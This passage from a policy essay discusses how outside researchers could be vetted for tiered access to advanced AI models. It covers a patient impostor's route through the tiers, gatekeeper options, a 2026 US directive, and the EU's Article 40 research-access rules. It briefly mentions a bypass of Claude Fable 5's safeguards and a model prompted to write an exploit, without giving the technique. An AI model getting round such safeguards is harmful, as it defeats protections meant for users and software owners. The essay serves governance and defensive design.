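Publication rights matter as much as access. Outsiders can already test some of Anthropic's safeguards for a reward through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but the terms generally require participants to keep the test questions, the safeguards and information about the models confidential. Anthropic may use and publish what they submit indefinitely. Those terms are understandable for a program meant to find weaknesses to fix, but they wouldn't suit a researcher who wants to tell the public whether a claim is true.

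She could stop at Tier 2 because she is studying the model, not anyone's software. Tier 3 is for researchers who want to test whether the model finds flaws that nobody planted.

Much of the design already exists, although no single scheme offers it to individuals.

| Element | What exists in 2026 | What this design adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and login | Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic; hardware keys at OpenAI | The same basic checks at every developer |
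| Entry without a record | Individuals can apply for the lowest cyber tiers | A practical test, and promotion for work that the host has rerun |
| Permitted work | Fewer refusals for approved individuals on some models | Less restricted tests of the strongest models on invented targets |
| Supervision | Usage logs; secure rooms and remote sessions for confidential data | Host-run sessions for people with no employer |
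| Publication | METR's right to publish findings about Anthropic without a veto | The same right for individuals |
| Expiry | Time limits on some data projects and on clearance to handle pathogens | Renewal that depends on past conduct |
| Appeal | Another attempt, in some cases | Written reasons and a second reviewer |

The appeal also needs a rule for the holder's own mistakes. If a mistake removes someone's approval, the holder should restore Tier 1 immediately and recheck the person within 14 days. Restoring the higher tiers immediately would be risky, because the mistake may also have let in someone who should never have passed.

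### A patient impostor

A skilled criminal with a genuine passport could reach Tier 3 by behaving perfectly until then. He could pass the practical test, publish a sound study, complete a second one in the sealed network and find a sponsor who trusts him. Nothing in the design would expose him along the way, because he would not yet have done anything wrong.

The design does limit what he gains. In Tier 2 he may learn some general techniques by watching the model, but the exploits work only on invented programs. In Tier 3 he can find real flaws, but only in one product whose owner knows he is looking. The host's logs record what the model found, so he can't hide a flaw by leaving it out of his report. He can use the flaw only until the owner repairs it, and if anybody uses it before then, he will be an obvious suspect. That would deter many criminals, but not one who can act from a country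 that won't extradite him.

The wait also makes access less useful to an impostor. If he needs six months to reach Tier 3, an open model may by then offer much of the ability he wanted, judging by the lag of 4 to 7 months that the AI Security Institute estimated for earlier models. Honest researchers face the same wait, and testing a model is much less useful once its developer has replaced it. Their record should therefore carry over to new models so that they don't have to start again. The impostor's record would carry over too, but requiring a new sponsor's signature and a new owner's permission for each Tier 3 project would slow him down a little without delaying anyone who only wants to run sealed tests.

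A state could get around the scheme more easily than a lone criminal, because it can supply a sponsor, an insurer and even a software company that gives permission. The three tiers therefore suit only abilities whose misuse would cause harm that can be contained and repaired. They would be a poor way to grant access to a model that could help design a pandemic virus, because even one misuse would be unacceptable.

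### An honest newcomer

Under the companies' present schemes, a self-taught programmer with no publications, no credit for finding flaws and no contacts in the field can apply for a lower tier, but she has little security work to list on the application. In this design, she takes the practical test, enters Tier 1, and can reach Tier 2 on the basis of one study, without a sponsor.

The researcher's main problem is likely to be the wait for review. If 1,000 newcomers a year each submit a study and an expert spends a week on each, the host needs more than 20 full-time reviewers. If software reruns the code and an expert spends half a day on the write-up and any odd results, the host needs only two or three. Faster review will miss some clever fake studies, but this is tolerable because Tier 2 gives access to little worth stealing.

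Account security can also lock out an honest researcher. OpenAI warns that anyone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. A company employee can ask a colleague to confirm their identity, but someone working alone may have nobody to ask. The host could let independent researchers name two people in advance who can confirm their identity by video, then wait before restoring access in case an attacker has persuaded those contacts.

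The design doesn't work for a newcomer who lives in a region the developer doesn't serve or who has no identity document the developer accepts. She could still send code to the host, which would run it in the sealed network and return only the scores. Because she would never control the model directly, the host could accept weaker evidence of who she is. Export controls or sanctions might forbid even that, regardless of any evidence about her own conduct.

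## Who should decide who gets access?

Good evidence helps an applicant only if the gatekeeper weighs it fairly and nobody overrules the result. Developers now make most decisions about access to AI models. A government could decide instead, or an independent body could, as committees already do for some health data. For any tiered system, RUSI asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

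| | Developer | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Best on the model, weaker on what hostile states are planning | Best on threats, but needs the developer's help to study the model | Depends on the experts it can hire or consult |
| Conflict of interest | Sells the model and picks who examines it | May favour its own industry or political allies | No product to sell, but may depend on a funder |
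| Speed | Can withdraw access at once and approve people in days or weeks | Can stop a release in a day, with no set time for reopening it | Months, on the European evidence |
| Accountability | Contracts and public criticism | Courts and elections, if outsiders can see the legal basis | Published rules and the courts |
| Reach across borders | Every country it serves | Its own companies, and through them their users abroad | The territory whose law created it |

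### Developers and their critics

A developer has the test results, the usage logs and direct control of the model, so it can act without waiting for anyone, whereas an outside body would have to ask the developer to act. In June 2026 Anthropic learned of a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. It tried the same requests on other models and trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

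But a developer that controls access also chooses its own critics. Mozilla found in 2024 that companies' control over access programmes let them favour research that suited their priorities or threatened their business less. For instance, Anthropic gave ten researchers access through a US government pilot, but only for climate change projects, and evaluations of Claude itself were out of scope. OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before its release were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. Its research access programme didn't reply to people it turned down. These details are two years old, and OpenAI has since recruited testers more widely, so this evidence is a better guide to companies' incentives than to their current practice.

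Developers also decide whose security to improve first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with the model can find flaws that a rival without it will miss, which leaves the rival's customers less safe. Anthropic had a public-spirited reason to start with companies such as Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, because so many people use their products. But these companies are also desirable customers, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

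In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), the Digital Rights Foundation raises a similar worry about OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind. The foundation asks who defines a "legitimate" user and how researchers outside Western institutions can expect equal treatment.

### The US restrictions of June 2026

A government can set one rule for every company, and its intelligence services may know of threats that developers don't. In June 2026, the United States government tried deciding who gets access.

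On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that participation was voluntary and the framework was still unfinished. RUSI adds that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

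A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

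Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

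Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. However, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Meta, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those of other public models. The government may have had further evidence, but it published none that outsiders could assess.

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Lutnick didn't mention any change to the restrictions on Fable 5 in his letter. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. The government was relying on who the users were rather than how strong the safeguards were, as any tiered scheme does.

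OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol the same day. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that, at the government's request, OpenAI started with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. This wording does not make clear whether officials approved the partners or were only told who they were. But O'Brien describes roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer.

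OpenAI accepted the limits because it thought they were the surest way to a broad release within weeks, but it objected in public. It said such a process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners who needed them, and shouldn't become "the long-term default".

The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Other developers could learn little from that explanation about how to avoid the same treatment.

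Sol's wider release followed in July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated it. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the centre's questions, according to Quartz (2026).

The episode is good evidence that a government can act quickly, but it is a poor model of accountability. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Officials also had conflicts of interest. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Trump had suggested that the government own stakes in AI companies. This doesn't prove that politics influenced the directive, but without published reasons nobody can rule it out.

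Anthropic itself says a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The EU has gone some way towards this. Its AI Act, RUSI points out, gives the AI Office published powers to request information from developers, evaluate their models and appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

### What it meant outside the United States

Foreign researchers lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 overnight under a US export-control directive, and no credentials or good conduct could have prevented it. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that such controls can also affect people who use a model indirectly, through a tool their employer has built on it.

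According to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*, former White House official Dean Ball took the directive to also cover non-Americans living in the United States. The article suggests that users might have had to prove their citizenship. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the order as written, a French student in Boston would have lost access to Fable 5 while an American criminal kept it. Nationality may be relevant when the concern is foreign governments, but it is a very crude guide to an individual's intentions.

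Fable 5 came back for users worldwide. But when the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations and was still negotiating with the government over access for its other partners, in the US and abroad.

RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, including Chinese models. If that happens, the United States will have less influence over how foreign researchers use AI. The government has kept a role since the directive ended, and now reviews applications for Anthropic's highest cyber tier.

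### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The closest working example of an independent gatekeeper comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 40(4) requires social media companies and other very large online services to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators vet the researchers, and the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the final decision. For most of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.

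European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out what coordinators should check. Applicants need to:

- prove that they belong to a research organisation, for example with an employment contract
- declare their independence from commercial interests and disclose who funds the project
- explain why they need the data and why the amount is proportionate
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential, and have a legal basis for using any personal data

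A company has little room to refuse a study because it dislikes the subject. According to Mozilla, the company can object only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information. Under the regulation, commercial concerns should normally change how researchers get the data, for instance through a secure environment, rather than whether they get it. The company can ask for time-limited mediation, but the outcome doesn't bind the coordinator.

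The affiliation rule shuts out researchers who work alone. Even some campaign groups may fail it, because EU law defines a research organisation as one whose main purpose is research or teaching. An easier route, for data that are already public, is open to researchers from non-profit bodies who meet the other conditions, according to *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, guidance from the Romanian regulator ANCOM.

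### How the first applications fared

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were part of a three-person team from two Dutch universities that applied for TikTok data the day the application portal opened in October 2025. The team wanted to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

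Their application failed on five of seven counts, including data security, independence from commercial interests and the justification for the data they wanted. It also failed to prove that the applicants were researchers. All of them worked full time at universities, but their documents weren't in English or Irish. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, accepts only those languages, according to its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The team had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose assessment turned out to be non-binding.

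Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that such sensitive data justify a high burden of proof, and they don't blame the regulator. They regret applying before much of the guidance was available. They advise applicants to treat the application as a legal procedure and to involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Even if the affiliation rule disappeared, a researcher without an institution would have none of these people to call on.

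Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported on 20 May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests for Big Tech data and that none had yet received any. A European Commission official said regulators were getting closer to granting access, so some researchers may have received data since.

Nearly seven months without a success is discouraging, though new procedures are often slow at first. A similar wait would do more harm to AI research, since the developer might replace the model before the study began. A company also may not cooperate, even when someone independent of it decides who gets access. The European Commission has already fined X while enforcing the rules on researchers' access to public data.

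### Mediated access to AI models

In 2024, Mozilla proposed that an independent body vet researchers who want access to closed AI models. The body would also distribute free credits and authorise access through a special interface or a sealed test environment. Companies could join voluntarily, and the body could be part of a public research agency or an AI safety institute. Mozilla suspected that a law might be necessary, because some companies had been reluctant to give even the UK's AI safety institute access to models before release.

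The proposal discusses several designs, which differ in how much power the developer keeps. In one, a review board recommends research projects and the developer makes the final decision. This is easy to set up, but the developer could still reject the studies it fears most. In another, several organisations each receive a key to a model, share it with researchers they trust and take responsibility for any misuse. That would help independent researchers, who would need to convince only one of these organisations. But because each organisation would share the blame for misuse, it may admit only people it already knows.

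A third design gives the researcher no direct access. The researcher writes test code using a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs it on the real ones and returns the results. This suits measurement well but is less useful for finding unexpected behaviour, which often requires the researcher to revise the tests after seeing the results.

No independent body seems to have taken on the whole job since. RUSI's taskforce has worked on secure access, and RUSI names it and the newer AI Evaluator Forum among the bodies that could develop shared standards. Such standards would make decisions more consistent, but somebody would still have to judge each application. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI have far deeper access than most researchers had in 2024, but the companies still choose them.

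In a sensible arrangement, the developer would keep the power to suspend an account immediately, since it sees misuse first. An independent body would decide researchers' applications and hear appeals against suspensions. The government would set the rules for dangerous capabilities and could block a release under a published law. The independent body should not copy Article 40's affiliation rule, which would exclude the people who have the fewest other ways to get access.

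### Fair process under any gatekeeper

Whoever decides, an applicant needs some protection against mistakes and bias. The table gives five safeguards and how gatekeepers have handled them.

| Safeguard | What it does for an honest applicant | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Shows what evidence to bring | Detailed at Anthropic, broad at OpenAI, set by law under Article 40, missing from the June directive |
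| Reasons for refusal | Let the applicant correct an error | Goanta and Iamnitchi learned which conditions they had failed; OpenAI's support staff can't explain its identity checks |
| Deadlines | Allow the applicant to plan a study | Days or weeks for Anthropic's lower two tiers; about 80 working days under Article 40 |
| Appeal | Corrects the gatekeeper's own errors | The courts under Article 40; another attempt at OpenAI, in some cases |
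| Statistics on admissions | Reveal bias that no single case can prove | The Article 40 portal publishes approved requests, which leaves out the refusals |

Gatekeepers can reasonably reply that clear criteria and detailed reasons for refusal teach impostors what to fake. In the earlier illustration, a malicious applicant had a 10 per cent chance of getting in at each of five attempts, and so a 41 per cent chance overall. If the reasons given for each refusal raise the chance on the next attempt by 10 percentage points, it reaches 50 per cent on the fifth attempt, and the overall chance rises to about 85 per cent.

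But with only two attempts, it would be 28 per cent, even with full reasons. In this invented case, limiting attempts protects the gatekeeper better than withholding reasons does. The limit shouldn't count corrections to a pending application, such as adding a missing translation, because being told to translate an employment contract is little help to an impostor who doesn't have one.

The objection does not rule out published criteria if they describe the evidence an applicant needs but not how the gatekeeper checks it. A company can announce that it accepts credited vulnerability reports without revealing which signs of forgery it looks for. The list of signs is a small secret that the gatekeeper can change after a leak, the kind Kerckhoffs thought acceptable.

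Decisions to restrict a whole model need criteria too. Anthropic is drafting some with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique in Amazon's report would score very low on how much it adds to existing tools. A government shouldn't simply adopt a scale written by the companies it regulates, but even an imperfect public scale would have given both sides specific criteria to debate in June.

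The gatekeeper can safely tell a rejected applicant that a document was missing or that the project fell outside the scheme. If it suspects fraud or relies on classified intelligence, it may have to give only a general category of reason. It should then show its full reasons to an independent reviewer who has the necessary clearance and can overturn the decision.

Deadlines and appeals help impostors very little. If a reviewer misses a deadline, the case should go to a more senior reviewer. If it were approved automatically, an attacker could flood the scheme with applications and wait for the deadlines to pass. Someone who had no part in the first decision should hear any appeal and check whether the original reviewer applied the published criteria to the evidence.

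A gatekeeper could also publish statistics on how many people applied, how many it admitted and how long they waited, by country, type of employer and tier. If it admitted 80 per cent of university applicants and 20 per cent of independent ones, it would have to explain the difference, which might reflect weaker applications or a biased review. It should round or withhold very small counts, as health data services do.
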